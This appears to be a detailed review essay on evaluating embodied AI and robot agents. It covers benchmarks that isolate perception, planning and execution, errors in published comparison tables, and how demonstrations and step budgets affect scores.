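Suppose a household task has three stages: the agent has to perceive the scene, plan the steps and carry them out. If the stages succeed independently 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, the agent completes $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 36\%$ of tasks. An agent with poor perception and good execution could get the same 36%, and so could one that succeeds about 71% of the time at every stage. The success rate doesn't tell a developer which stage to work on, although the choice matters a great deal:

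| Improvement | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Perfect perception | 40% |
| Perfect planning | 45% |
| Perfect execution | 72% |

Real failures are harder to sort by cause. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey, lists nine possible causes of a single failed episode, including misunderstood language, physical contact and faults in the simulator. Testing many kinds of task doesn't by itself identify the cause. Another survey, *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), points out that a task may require perception, planning and action but still produce only one overall score.

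### Giving each stage correct inputs

A benchmark can test one stage separately by giving the agent correct inputs for it, so that mistakes in earlier stages can't affect the result. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides decision-making into four parts and tests a language model on one part at a time, using human annotations or conventional software for the rest. It covers 438 tasks, 338 in VirtualHome and 100 from BEHAVIOR.

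| Part | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | The instruction and the state of the room | Goal conditions, such as "the fridge is not stained" |
| Subgoal decomposition | The state of the room and the correct goal | A series of states: rag next to sink, sink on, rag soaked, sink off, fridge open, fridge clean |
| Action sequencing | The state of the room and the correct goal | A series of actions: grasp the rag, place it next to the sink, turn on the sink, soak the rag, turn off the sink, open the fridge, clean the fridge |
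| Transition modelling | The names of the actions and the task | A rule for each action: to soak an object, the agent must hold it next to a running sink |

The action sequence is missing a step under the rule in the last row, because the agent puts the rag down and doesn't pick it up again before soaking it. Li and colleagues report that the sequence runs successfully, so the simulator's rule must be more lenient than the one in the example.

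The benchmark scores goal interpretation with F1, which combines the share of the model's conditions that are correct with the share of the correct conditions that the model found. It runs action sequences in the simulator. For subgoals, a search program first finds actions that would produce each state. For transition models, a planning program tries to reach the goal using the model's rules.

When an action sequence can't run, the software also classifies the error as malformed output, a reference to something that doesn't exist, a missing step, steps in the wrong order or an impossible action. On BEHAVIOR, 53% of GPT-4o's action sequences ran to the end. Another 36% were missing a step, such as opening a container before taking something out, and 9% had steps in the wrong order. GPT-4o achieved the goal in 47% of tasks, so in six of the 100 tasks every action worked but the plan didn't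 achieve the goal. This breakdown is much more useful to a developer than the success rate alone.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier. These are the BEHAVIOR results for four of them. The first column gives F1 and the others give success rates, all in percent.

| Model | Goal interpretation | Subgoal decomposition | Action sequencing | Transition modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
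| o1-preview | 82 | 57 | 81 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 39 | 60 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 48 | 47 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 31 | 42 | 39 |

The four models interpret goals about equally well, but o1-preview's action sequences succeed almost twice as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Comparing scores across columns is less reliable, because only F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. A model with an F1 of 80% on goals and a 60% success rate on actions isn't necessarily better at interpreting goals than at producing action sequences.

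Goal interpretation was much worse in VirtualHome, where the best F1 was 43%. GPT-4o found 59% of the correct conditions there, but only 26% of the conditions it listed were correct. It often listed intermediate steps as goals, such as an open freezer when the task was to have a drink. The models also took everyday language too literally. For "serve a meal", all of them put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate.

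A stage tested with correct inputs can perform better or worse than it does in a working agent. GPT-4o's success rate on BEHAVIOR fell from 48% to 38% when it had to decompose goals it had interpreted itself. Its success rate on action sequencing rose from 47% to 59% when it received feedback and could replan.

All four parts belong to planning. A text description of the room replaces perception, and the simulator carries out every action. The benchmark can therefore locate an error within planning precisely, but it can't show whether an agent with a camera and an arm would have failed in perception or execution.

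### Stripping a task down to one skill

NativeEmbodied, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, also tests perception and movement. It has 1,085 samples in AI2-THOR, and the agent chooses the distance or angle of every movement itself, such as 0.8 metres forward or 15 degrees to the right. The benchmark has three full tasks. In exploration, the agent answers a question about the room, such as how many ladles are in it. In search, it must approach an object and align the crosshair in the centre of its view with that object. In interaction, it must put one object in or on another.

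Four other tests remove as much as possible except one skill:

- Perception: the agent lists every object in an image, with its position and what it is on or in.
- Alignment: the target is nearby and already in view, and the agent can only turn its camera to centre it.
- Navigation: the target is visible from the far corner of the room, and the agent has to get within one metre of it.
- Planning: the agent does an interaction task, but ready-made commands handle the movement.

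The table gives results in percent for six of the 15 models. Perception is an F1 score and the rest are success rates.

| Model | Perception | Alignment | Navigation | Planning | Search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84 | 64 | 63 | 73 | 35 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 45 | 42 | 68 | 14 | 34 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80 | 39 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74 | 10 | 48 | 55 | 3 | 20 |
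| GPT-4o | 74 | 8 | 50 | 59 | 1 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76 | 13 | 61 | 38 | 2 | 8 |

Most of the 15 models could name what was in front of them and order the steps of a chore, but had trouble pointing a camera at an object they could already see. OpenAI's o3 was the only one to succeed in more than half of the alignment tests, and it also had the best search score, 35%. The search percentages are consistent with a total of 153 tasks, which would mean GPT-4o completed one.

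Since a search ends with navigation and alignment, the product of those two skill scores should roughly predict the search score. For o3, $0.64 \times 0.63$ gives 40%, and the actual score is 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the prediction is 19% and the actual score is 14%. Somewhat lower actual scores make sense because the agent has to find the object first. But for Claude 4 Opus, the prediction is 21% and the actual score is 5%, so something went wrong in its searches that the separate tests don't measure.

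Separate tests can also reveal opposing effects that could cancel out in a full task's success rate. When Peng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus reason before each action, perception and planning improved, while alignment and navigation got worse.

### Taking over one stage of the full task

The opposite method keeps the full task but does one stage for the agent. If the success rate rises sharply, that stage was holding the agent back. (EmbodiedBench's test without images works the other way round, by taking an input away.)

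To connect skills to full tasks, Peng and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet four kinds of help, one at a time: a correct text description of each image, a command that points the camera at a visible object, a command that teleports the agent to one, and a ready-made list of subtasks. The description made no significant difference. Teleporting and the list both helped with exploration and interaction. In search, the camera command helped most and teleporting also helped, but the list had little effect.

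Peng and colleagues conclude from this that advanced models already perceive well enough. The experiment doesn't establish this, because fixing one weak stage has little effect if another stage usually fails. For example, if perception succeeds 70% of the time and everything after it succeeds 5% of the time, perfect perception raises the success rate only from 3.5% to 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 3% of searches, so better perception had little room to show a benefit. They also tested only one model. Since o3 is much better at alignment, the camera command might help it less.

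*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to newer models. Its agents control a simulated robot arm in 35 science experiments, such as measuring gravity with a pendulum or finding the concentration of an acid. The agent has to choose an experimental method, operate the apparatus, read the instruments through cameras and decide when it has enough readings. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of seven agents, succeeded in 41.4% of the tasks.

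Gao and colleagues tested two kinds of help with three agents on five of the tasks. Telling the agents which method to use did not raise any agent's success rate, but carrying out every physical operation for them raised the rates from at most 20% to at least 70%. In the wider benchmark, exact depth measurements and automatic motion planning changed success rates by at most ten percentage points. This is strong evidence that the main obstacle on those five tasks was handling the apparatus, rather than knowing what to do, judging distances or avoiding collisions.

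Four weaker agents gained 10 to 27 points when they were given ready-made skills for grasping, placing and pressing, but they still didn't match Claude Opus 5.5, which worked without those skills. Even with the skills, they often took too few readings or misread the instruments, weaknesses that are hard to detect in an agent that rarely gets as far as taking a reading.

### Recording where an attempt stops

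A benchmark can also record how far each attempt gets, without changing the task. EmbodiedLab has six milestones for its measurement tasks:

1. The robot acts on the apparatus.
2. The apparatus is ready for a measurement.
3. The agent takes a valid reading.
4. It has enough valid readings.
5. Its result is accurate and passes the other checks.
6. It has put the equipment back.

Among the strongest agents, about half of the failed attempts (49% to 56%) reached the fourth milestone. In those attempts, the agent operated the apparatus well enough to collect the data but then submitted an inaccurate result or left the experiment incomplete.

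Milestones show where an attempt stopped but not why. An agent that never takes a valid reading in a pendulum experiment may have misunderstood the experiment or knocked over the pendulum. Where an agent stops can also depend as much on the test as on the agent. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve robotics problems by writing code, two agents that failed the same test failed at the same stage 50% of the time. Chance alone would give 26%, after allowing for some stages causing more failures than others. A developer should therefore check whether other agents get stuck at the same point before treating it as a weakness of one model.

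Some benchmarks also test whether an agent knows that the task is done, a final stage separate from perception, planning and execution. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) scores 1,000 episodes twice, once for whether the agent changed the world correctly and once for whether its final report was correct, so an agent that finishes the task but reports the wrong outcome fails only the second score. In one of the eight groups of tasks, most models changed the world correctly more than 80% of the time, so failures there mostly reflect how the agent judged its own work.

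### When the parts work but the combination fails

*Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that can reason and move can also do both together. It has 30 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. "Mind" tasks require memory or inference but only simple movements, such as matching cards that the robot turns over two at a time. "Act" tasks specify what to do but require precision or good timing, such as spacing dominoes so that they knock each other over. "Mind2Act" tasks require both. In one, the robot adds ingredients in an order it has to remember, then turns down the stove when the pot reaches the right temperature.

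GPT-6 Astra was the best system overall. The table gives its success rates in percent, with 100 episodes per cell except in the bottom row. The "Product" column multiplies the Mind and Act rates. Huang and colleagues use this product as a reference point for the combined tasks because they would expect that rate if each task needed one independent success of each kind.

| Difficulty | Mind | Act | Product | Mind2Act |
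|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 | 44 | 28 | 26 |
| Medium | 50 | 39 | 20 | 7 |
| Hard | 44 | 34 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 52.7 | 39.0 | 21 | 12.0 |

Overall, Astra does much worse on the combined tasks than the product predicts. Huang and colleagues see combining reasoning and execution as the main open problem, but they warn that the comparison doesn't prove it, because the three groups contain different tasks and the combined ones are longer. In the demonstrations, combined tasks average 100 seconds, compared with 59 for Mind and 24 for Act.

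The split by difficulty suggests that length may explain much of the gap. On easy tasks, Astra's result almost exactly matches the product's prediction. If the harder tasks needed two successes of each kind instead of one, the prediction would be about 4% for medium and 2% for hard, slightly below what Astra achieved. For trained policies, the product is too low rather than too high. It predicts 0.4% for π0.5, which succeeded in 3.6% of the combined tasks. To isolate the effect of combining skills, researchers would need to give the agent the same long task but handle its memory or movements for it, as EmbodiedLab does for physical operations.

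Huang and colleagues also examine individual failures in three systems. They use rules applied to the simulator's event record, together with a language model judge, to identify where each episode first went wrong and attribute the failure to reasoning, execution or the combination of the two. The event record helps with cases that are hard to judge from video, such as whether the robot chose the wrong object or chose the right one and failed to place it.

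### Asking questions about still images

A benchmark can also ask models questions about recorded scenes, which takes fewer resources than running a simulator. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has 6,092 questions, largely based on recordings of real robots. They cover understanding instructions, perception, planning, affordances (where to touch an object, how to move it or where the robot should stand) and failure analysis.

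On the failure questions, which test diagnosis from images, people and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both identified planning errors, such as a missing step, 81% of the time. When the movement went wrong, for example because the gripper was in the right place at the wrong angle, people were right only 47% of the time and the best model 44%. Sorting failures by looking at recordings is therefore likely to be much less reliable for execution than for planning, which is a reason for caution about error breakdowns like the one for GPT-4o on EmbodiedBench.

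Luo and colleagues tested whether models could answer without the images. GPT-5.4 then scored 27% on perception and 26% on affordances, close to guessing. On long-horizon planning, however, it scored 73.7 without images and 70.9 with them. Human participants scored 54.5, below every closed model in the study. A multimodal model grades each plan by comparing it with an annotated list of steps and judging which required changes, such as an open drawer, the plan would achieve. The planning scores seem to depend more on general knowledge and on writing plans in the expected form than on seeing the scene. Similarly, GPT-4o's household results on EmbodiedBench barely changed without images.

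To test whether the questions predict robot control, Luo and colleagues turned several open vision-language models into robot policies with a little training, then compared each model's answers with its policy's performance. On CALVIN, the correlation was 0.88 for questions about perceiving objects and 0.83 for questions about perceiving scenes, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On LIBERO-10, a group of ten LIBERO tasks, affordance questions were the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68.

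These correlations could help a developer choose a model to build a policy on. They don't show that perception causes success on CALVIN, because a generally better model may do better on both tests. With only a few models, one unusual result could change the correlation considerably. LIBERO also rewards policies that memorise demonstrations, so a good predictor of LIBERO scores may not predict skill on unfamiliar tasks.

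### Can a still image test recovery?

The main objection to these tests is that the model's answer never changes what it sees next. *SCOPER* (2026), which evaluates agents in interactive tasks, argues that fixed recordings can't test whether an agent looks for missing evidence, revises its plan or recovers from its own failures.

*Static and Plugged* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends static tests, arguing that success usually depends on a few key moments, such as identifying the target or grasping it in the right place, and that the path between them matters little except in navigation. Its benchmark, StaticEmbodiedBench, therefore uses single images from those moments. A test takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with ten or more in a simulator or on a real robot, and needs no special hardware.

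The benchmark has 1,000 questions for vision-language models. Planning and perception questions use the first image of a task. "Stage-wise reasoning" questions use an image from roughly 50% to 75% of the way through it and ask which step the robot has reached and what it should do next. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, scored 89% on planning, 80% on perception and 53% on stage-wise reasoning. A static test can therefore show that a model is better at making a plan than at tracking progress through it.

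The test for trained policies uses 100 tasks that a person completed by remotely controlling a real arm. The score depends on how closely the policy's movements match the person's, on a logarithmic scale from 100 points for an error of a millimetre or less to zero for a metre or more. An error of one centimetre would score about 67. This scoring fits poorly with the argument for static tests, because if the path between key moments doesn't matter, a policy that takes a different but equally good path shouldn't lose points.

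Xiao and colleagues also compared static scores with real performance by running one policy, Octo, on 50 of the tasks with a real arm. The static scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of the results, which accounts for less than half of the variation ($0.66^2 \approx 0.44$). Because they tested only one policy, the result shows only that the static test can partly predict which tasks Octo does poorly on. They would need to run several policies on the real arm to show that the test can rank them correctly. They didn't measure the correlation for vision-language models, arguing that the gap between static and real performance is often negligible for planning and other high-level decisions.

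Results from interactive benchmarks make that assumption doubtful. Replanning after feedback helped GPT-4o on Embodied Agent Interface, and in UniETP, Qwen3.6-27B did much worse without a signal that its actions had worked. Static questions can test part of this ability, as with RoboBench's questions about whether a subtask is complete. But as *Multimodal Embodied Agents* points out, researchers still have to test whether such judgements improve what the agent does next, which requires letting it act.

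## How accurate are the entries in the comparison tables?

The numbers in the comparison tables mostly match the original papers, but they often count something other than what the column heading suggests. The labels and ticks are less reliable, which can mislead researchers who use the tables to choose a benchmark. For example, someone who wants to test step-by-step movement might skip ALFRED because it is labelled "high", although its agents have to move one step at a time.

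The comparison tables in EmbodiedBench (Yang et al.), NativeEmbodied (Peng et al.) and UniETP (Xu et al.) cover many of the same benchmarks. All three contain entries that the benchmarks' original papers contradict.

### Action levels

Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both label ALFRED's action level "high". But its 13 actions include moving ahead, turning and tilting the camera, which Shridhar and colleagues call low-level. Picking up an object, however, takes only one command, so "mixed" would be the fairest label. "High" does fit how researchers later used ALFRED with language models. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single moves with skills such as "find an apple", and Yang and colleagues built EmbodiedBench's ALFRED tasks on its software.

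BEHAVIOR-1K is also labelled "high", which creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues' table gives its focus as both planning and control. One of their agents turned camera images directly into joint commands and had a success rate of zero on all three activities they tested. Agents that chose among ready-made commands succeeded 42% to 88% of the time, so "high" describes only the interface that worked. Choi and colleagues make the opposite error by citing BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulator with no high-level interface for language planners. Li and colleagues' agents had six high-level commands (pick, place, push, navigate, dip and wipe).

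The "low" action-level label for VLABench fits the trained policies the benchmark was designed for, as Yang and colleagues explain in a footnote. But the same row has a tick for language-model support, and language models in VLABench only arrange ready-made skills. A reader who combined the two entries would wrongly think that VLABench tests whether a language model can control a robot arm.

### "Native" actions and multiple action levels

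Peng and colleagues give LoTa-Bench a tick in their "Native" column, which is for benchmarks where agents must set their own distances and angles. The tick is clearly wrong, because LoTa-Bench's agents have no movement commands. Choi and colleagues chose object navigation over commands such as "move forward" and "rotate", and they assume that the agent already knows where every object is. "Find an apple" is therefore very close to "teleport to the desk", the kind of command Peng and colleagues object to.

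GOAT-Bench's tick is inconsistent with the rest of the column. EmbodiedBench has a cross because its moves have a fixed size, but GOAT-Bench's moves do too. The agent in GOAT-Bench (Khanna et al.) always moves forward by 0.25 metres and turns by 30 degrees.

NativeEmbodied's own tick also needs qualifying. Its planning test replaces the basic movements with ready-made navigation functions. In its interaction tasks, "pick up" is a single command, so only the agent's own movement is native.

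EmbodiedBench is listed as "High & Low" in the first two tables but has a cross for multiple action levels in the third, by Xu and colleagues. Both entries are defensible. Xu and colleagues add an asterisk to show that they considered only EmbodiedBench's planning tasks, which all use high-level commands. Their column also records whether researchers can vary a benchmark's difficulty by changing the action level, rather than which levels its tasks use. EmbodiedBench has high-level household tasks and low-level navigation tasks, but no task that an agent can attempt at both levels.

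By that standard, ALFWorld should have a tick instead of a cross. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) connects each text game to the matching ALFRED scene, although researchers usually treat it as a text-only benchmark. An agent can type commands, or it can see the scene through a camera and carry out the individual movements. The paper's agent completed 40% of tasks in familiar rooms and 35% in unfamiliar ones when it used text. In the visual version, where an object detector described each image and a controller translated commands into movements, it completed 19% and 10%. ALFWorld therefore compared two action levels on the same tasks years before UniETP, although the visual version also made perception harder.

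### What the numbers count

Yang and colleagues list 3,062 for ALFRED under "#Test Tasks", and Peng and colleagues list the same figure under "Size". This figure is the number of written instructions. At least three people described each demonstration, so the instructions cover only about 1,000 demonstrations.

The entry of 3,919 for GOAT-Bench is the sum of the goals in three validation sets, which have 1,760, 877 and 1,282. A goal is a target that can appear in more than one episode. According to Zhao and colleagues, the third set has 360 episodes, in which the agent has to carry out 2,669 searches. That set's size could therefore be given as 360 episodes, 1,282 goals or 2,669 searches.

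LoTa-Bench's count of 308 combines 208 tasks from ALFRED with 100 in VirtualHome. The VirtualHome tasks have 195 instructions, so their count would almost double if the table counted instructions, as it does for ALFRED. Each of BEHAVIOR-1K's 1,000 activity definitions and VLABench's 100 task categories can produce many different episodes, so these figures don't show that ALFRED is three times the size of BEHAVIOR-1K.

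Xu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by counting types of task, but their units vary too. They list "7+5" types for LoTa-Bench, seven from ALFRED and five from VirtualHome. The correct figure is 6+5, because LoTa-Bench left out the ALFRED tasks with two objects of the same kind, as its planner couldn't tell the objects apart. EmbodiedBench later added support for such tasks, so the 7 in its row is right.

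Language Rearrangement's entry is 10, which matches the number of test sets in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023). Several of these sets differ only in wording. "Find an apple and put it away in the fridge" and "In the fridge, stow an apple" belong to different test sets but require the same behaviour. ALFRED's seven types differ in what the agent has to do, such as heating an object or cleaning it.

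### Ticks and crosses

The tables differ on whether ALFWorld includes images. Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues give it a cross for "multimodal", while Xu and colleagues give it a tick for vision. The tick is correct for the whole benchmark, but language models normally use the text-only version, for which the cross is correct. For example, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses the text mode and gives a language model ten text skills.

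Yang and colleagues give Language Rearrangement a cross for language-model support, although Szot and colleagues tested three general models on it without further training. ChatGPT completed 22% of the tasks, LLaMA-65B 12% and IDEFICS, which also received an image, 6%. Yang and colleagues may have meant that the benchmark had no standard software for testing different models.

The "fine-grained" column, which marks benchmarks that report more than a single overall score, is the least consistent. Language Rearrangement has a tick, presumably because Szot and colleagues report results for each kind of instruction. VLMbench has a cross, although Zheng and colleagues report results for eight task categories and eight kinds of variation, such as colour and size.

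Zheng and colleagues also measured grasping and movement separately. In the shape-sorting tasks with familiar objects, their agent grasped the correct object 73% of the time. Given a correct grasp prepared in advance, it completed the remaining movement 24% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 17%, which is also its actual success rate on the whole task. In another test, they gave the agent the correct positions and left it to estimate only the angles. Its success rate at picking and placing familiar objects rose from 28% to 84%, whereas giving it the correct angles made no difference. These tests locate the agent's weakness much more precisely than most suites with a tick do.

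Other crosses in this column are also doubtful. Shridhar and colleagues scored ALFRED's sub-goals separately, and Khanna and colleagues compared goals given as categories, descriptions and photos. Choi and colleagues attributed 162 of GPT-3's failures on ALFRED tasks to six causes. EmbodiedEval also has a cross in Peng and colleagues' table, although it has separate results for five task categories.

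### Why the entries go wrong

Many errors come from describing a benchmark by only one of its uses. ALFRED can test single moves or planning with ready-made skills, so one label can't cover both. Yang and colleagues were comparing ways to evaluate language models, so they were interested in the later use, planning.

Errors also seem to pass from one table to the next. Peng and colleagues' table shares eight rows with Yang and colleagues' earlier one, and the two tables give identical sizes, action levels and marks for images and fine-grained scoring in all eight. Both list 3,919 as the size of GOAT-Bench, a figure that anyone working from the GOAT-Bench paper would reach only by choosing to count goals and adding up three sets. Peng and colleagues probably took these entries from the earlier table or a common source, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the entries are right.

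Another difficulty is that the columns tend to set the new benchmark apart. In the NativeEmbodied, UniETP and VLMbench tables, the new benchmark is the only one with every tick. In EmbodiedBench's table, VLABench also has all three ticks, but only EmbodiedBench has both action levels as well. Each table's makers know their own benchmark in detail but have to judge about ten others by a criterion those benchmarks weren't designed around. They have little reason to look for an exception in an older paper's appendix, which is where Zheng and colleagues put their separate grasping results.

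These tables are still useful. They let a reader compare about ten benchmarks in half a page and quickly see what a new benchmark is for. NativeEmbodied's "Native" column, for example, makes the benchmark's purpose clear even though some of the entries are wrong. Many entries are correct. VLMbench's 4,760 is the sum of its 2,380 test set-ups with familiar objects and colours and 2,380 with new ones, and AgentBench is correctly marked with a cross for images because Liu and colleagues designed it for text-only models. Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also flagged some of the awkward cases in notes. But readers should check the original paper before relying on a row about someone else's benchmark.

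### A stricter rule for evidence

The 2026 survey *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* has a rule that would prevent some of these errors. The survey classifies how researchers build benchmarks, from writing the tasks to running the evaluation. Each stage can be manual, automated with conventional scripts, assisted by AI models, or run by AI agents that check and revise their own work under human oversight.

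The survey codes a benchmark only when a primary paper, an official release page or a documented repository gives evidence of how its makers built it. Later reuse and reputation don't count as evidence. If a paper gives no direct evidence that a stage was automated, the survey codes the stage as "manual or unspecified". According to the survey, many teams use automated tools without documenting them, so a guess in either direction could be wrong.

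Under this rule, the tables could not list ALFRED's action level as "high", because that label depends on later reuse of the benchmark. The rule would also require evidence for LoTa-Bench's "native" tick, which the original paper contradicts.

The rule is imprecise because "manual or unspecified" groups a team that did everything by hand with one that didn't describe its methods. Ticks and crosses have the same weakness. ALFRED has a cross for language-model support because its 2019 paper doesn't discuss testing general models, whereas LoTa-Bench has a cross for images because it deliberately tests planners that receive only text. A third mark for "not documented" would separate the two cases.

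Some benchmarks, such as BEHAVIOR-1K, have several documented interfaces. Even with good evidence, a table that includes such benchmarks needs separate columns for the original interface and the one that language models use.

### A corrected table

The table below makes that separation for the twelve benchmarks in EmbodiedBench's table. "Help supplied" means information or software that spares the agent part of the work. It refers to the original experiments unless otherwise noted.

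| Benchmark | Simulator | Original action interface | Interface used with language models | What the table's number counts | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | TextWorld; AI2-THOR for images | Text commands, or single moves | Text commands | 274 tasks | List of furniture; a map in the visual version |
| ALFRED | AI2-THOR | Single moves and object commands | Skills, such as "find an apple" | 3,062 instructions | Step-by-step directions |
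| VLMbench | CoppeliaSim | Gripper positions and angles | Binned arm commands, in EmbodiedBench | 4,760 test set-ups | Division into steps, gripper state, corrected grasps |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | OmniGibson | Joint commands, or ready-made commands | Joint angles or gripper poses, with GPT-6 Astra | 1,000 activity definitions | Assisted grasping with the ready-made commands |
| Language Rearrangement | Habitat 2.0 | 70 skills | The same skills | 1,000 tasks | List of objects and furniture for general models |
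| GOAT-Bench | Habitat | Fixed-size moves and turns | Navigation tools, in NavHarness | 3,919 goals | Depth and exact position |
| AgentBench | Eight environments, including ALFWorld | Text commands | The same | 1,091 tasks, 50 of them household | Text description of the room |
| LoTa-Bench | AI2-THOR and VirtualHome | Skills | The same | 308 tasks | Object locations, worked examples |
| VisualAgentBench | OmniGibson for household tasks | High-level commands | The same | 746 tasks, 181 of them household | Training examples for open models |
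| Embodied Agent Interface | VirtualHome and iGibson 2.0 | Written goals, plans and rules | The same | 438 tasks | State of the room; correct goals for some tests |
| VLABench | MuJoCo | Motor commands | Library of skills | 100 task categories | Ready-made skills for language models |
| EmbodiedBench | AI2-THOR, Habitat 2.0 and CoppeliaSim | Skills, fixed-size moves or binned arm commands | The same | 1,128 test instances | Worked examples and feedback; object positions for the arm |

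The last column can change how a benchmark's label should be interpreted. VLMbench is labelled "low", but Zheng and colleagues divided each task into the correct sequence of steps before testing and told the agent whether the gripper should be open or closed at each step. If the agent's estimated grasp was within 5 centimetres and 10 degrees of one prepared in advance, the software used the prepared grasp. The agent had to find the right object and estimate where to move, but it didn't have to plan the steps or grasp with much precision.

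## Do scores hold without demonstrations, extra steps and a paused world?

A score depends on how researchers ran the test as well as on the benchmark's tasks and actions. Three of the most important test conditions have no column in any of the comparison tables:

- whether the agent could study demonstrations of the task;
- how many steps it could take (the step budget);
- whether the simulator waited while the agent was thinking.

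A robot in someone's kitchen may have no demonstrations of a new chore and can't pause its surroundings. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, published in October 2026, provides the most evidence on how much these conditions matter. It tests GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks with demonstrations and under two step budgets, then on eight real robots without demonstrations or a paused world.

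### Twelve benchmarks with demonstrations

Astra prepares notes and code from a benchmark's demonstrations. These typically contain written instructions, recorded arm positions, example images, Python programs for calculating movements, and advice on checking for and recovering from mistakes. During a test, Astra looks up a recorded movement and adapts it to the scene. In one two-handed task, for example, it corrected for a work surface whose height differed from the demonstration's by 4 to 5 centimetres.

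Two benchmarks are exceptions. RoboLab has no training data, so Astra had no notes there. For LIBERO-PRO, the notes came from a public record of another system's practice attempts.

The study first applied each benchmark's official step limit, then allowed up to ten times as many steps. In the manipulation tests, the extra steps normally continued the same episode without a reset, so a dropped object stayed where it fell. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows the best policy result the study lists from earlier work, always at the official limit.

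| Benchmark | Tasks | Episodes | Astra, official limit | Astra, up to 10 times the limit | Best earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered LIBERO tasks | 800 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 50.0 |
| LIBERO-Long++ | Short chains of skills amid clutter | 120 | 97.5 | 100 | 82.0 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of skills | 90 | 82.2 | 98.9 | 44.0 |
| SIMPLE | Humanoid moving and handling objects | 80 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 92.5 |
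| RxR-CE | Route following | 100 | 82 | 90 | 76.5 |
| R2R-CE | Route following | 100 | 80 | 88 | 77.4 |
| DexJoCo | Multi-fingered hands | 55 | 78.2 | 87.3 | 40.3 |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed manipulation | 210 | 27.6 | 81.9 | 29.6 |
| RoboLab | Mostly pick-and-place | not given | 57.1 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
| Bench2Dex | Two multi-fingered hands | 78 | 25.6 | 61.5 | 25.5 |
| BEHAVIOR | Household chores | 100 | 37 | not run | 14.8 |
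| LHPR-VLN | Navigation to several goals in order | 114 | 21.1 | 28.9 | 2.4 |

Only the results at the official limit allow a fair comparison with earlier policies, because those policies never ran with ten times the steps. At that limit, Astra still leads on most benchmarks, but not on RoboDojo, where it scored 27.6% and the best policy scored 29.6%. With 210 episodes, Astra's standard error is about three points, so the two are roughly level. The study's summary chart shows 54.2% for Astra at the official limit, but that figure comes from a run that also used a trained policy.

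Some of the other comparisons are also uneven. LIBERO-PRO's "official" limit was 10,000 steps or 100 decisions, while LIBERO-Long++ allowed 600 to 800 steps. Astra therefore already had plenty of time to correct mistakes on LIBERO-PRO. For LHPR-VLN, the researchers kept only the 114 of 205 episodes in which every target was visible from the reference route. The BEHAVIOR comparison is out of date because the winner of the 2026 challenge fully succeeded in 48.2% of episodes.

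### How much do demonstrations help?

SIMPLE provides the clearest evidence on demonstrations because Astra attempted the same 120 episodes with and without them. At the official limit, Astra succeeded in 85 episodes (70.8%) without demonstrations and 109 (90.8%) with them. A trained policy, Ψ₀, succeeded in 108. In the 81 episodes Astra solved both ways, demonstrations reduced the average number of steps from 377 to 210.

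Extra steps can replace demonstrations on easier tasks. The study has complete results for every combination of demonstrations and step budget on 80 SIMPLE episodes:

| | Official limit | Up to 10 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 65 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| With demonstrations | 77 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

Demonstrations mattered at the official limit but made no difference once Astra had enough time to correct its mistakes. The researchers chose these episodes because their results were complete, so they may not represent the whole benchmark.

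Demonstrations help much less when they show a different task. RoboDojo's "open" tasks have no demonstrations, so Astra studied those for the other 34 tasks. It succeeded in 15% of open episodes at the official limit, compared with 31% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, which gave it no demonstrations. The two studies used different set-ups, and 15% is only six of 40 episodes, but there is no sign that studying the other tasks helped. On RoboDojo's memory tasks, which have their own demonstrations, Astra scored 70%, compared with 38.7% without them in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

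Other evidence on demonstrations is mixed. According to the October study's review of related work, Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, while another project, RoboICL, improved results by combining demonstrations with a memory of earlier interactions. How the agent uses demonstrations may therefore matter as much as whether it has them.

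### What do the extra steps buy?

The extra steps helped most on RoboDojo, where Astra completed about three-quarters of the episodes it hadn't finished within the official limit. Its success rate on precision tasks rose from 15% to 87.5%. Astra often detected a missed hole or grasp and tried again, so the official limit had cut off attempts that could still succeed.

More steps can't undo every mistake. In a RoboDojo task that involves pouring liquid into a cup, Astra succeeded in three of five episodes under both budgets. In one failure, it knocked the cup over early on, then stood it up and resumed pouring, but couldn't recover the spilled liquid. In another task, which required storing a laptop and headphones, it hung the headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust them and pulled them off. Astra never completed that task, even though the extended episodes averaged 19 hours of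 computation.

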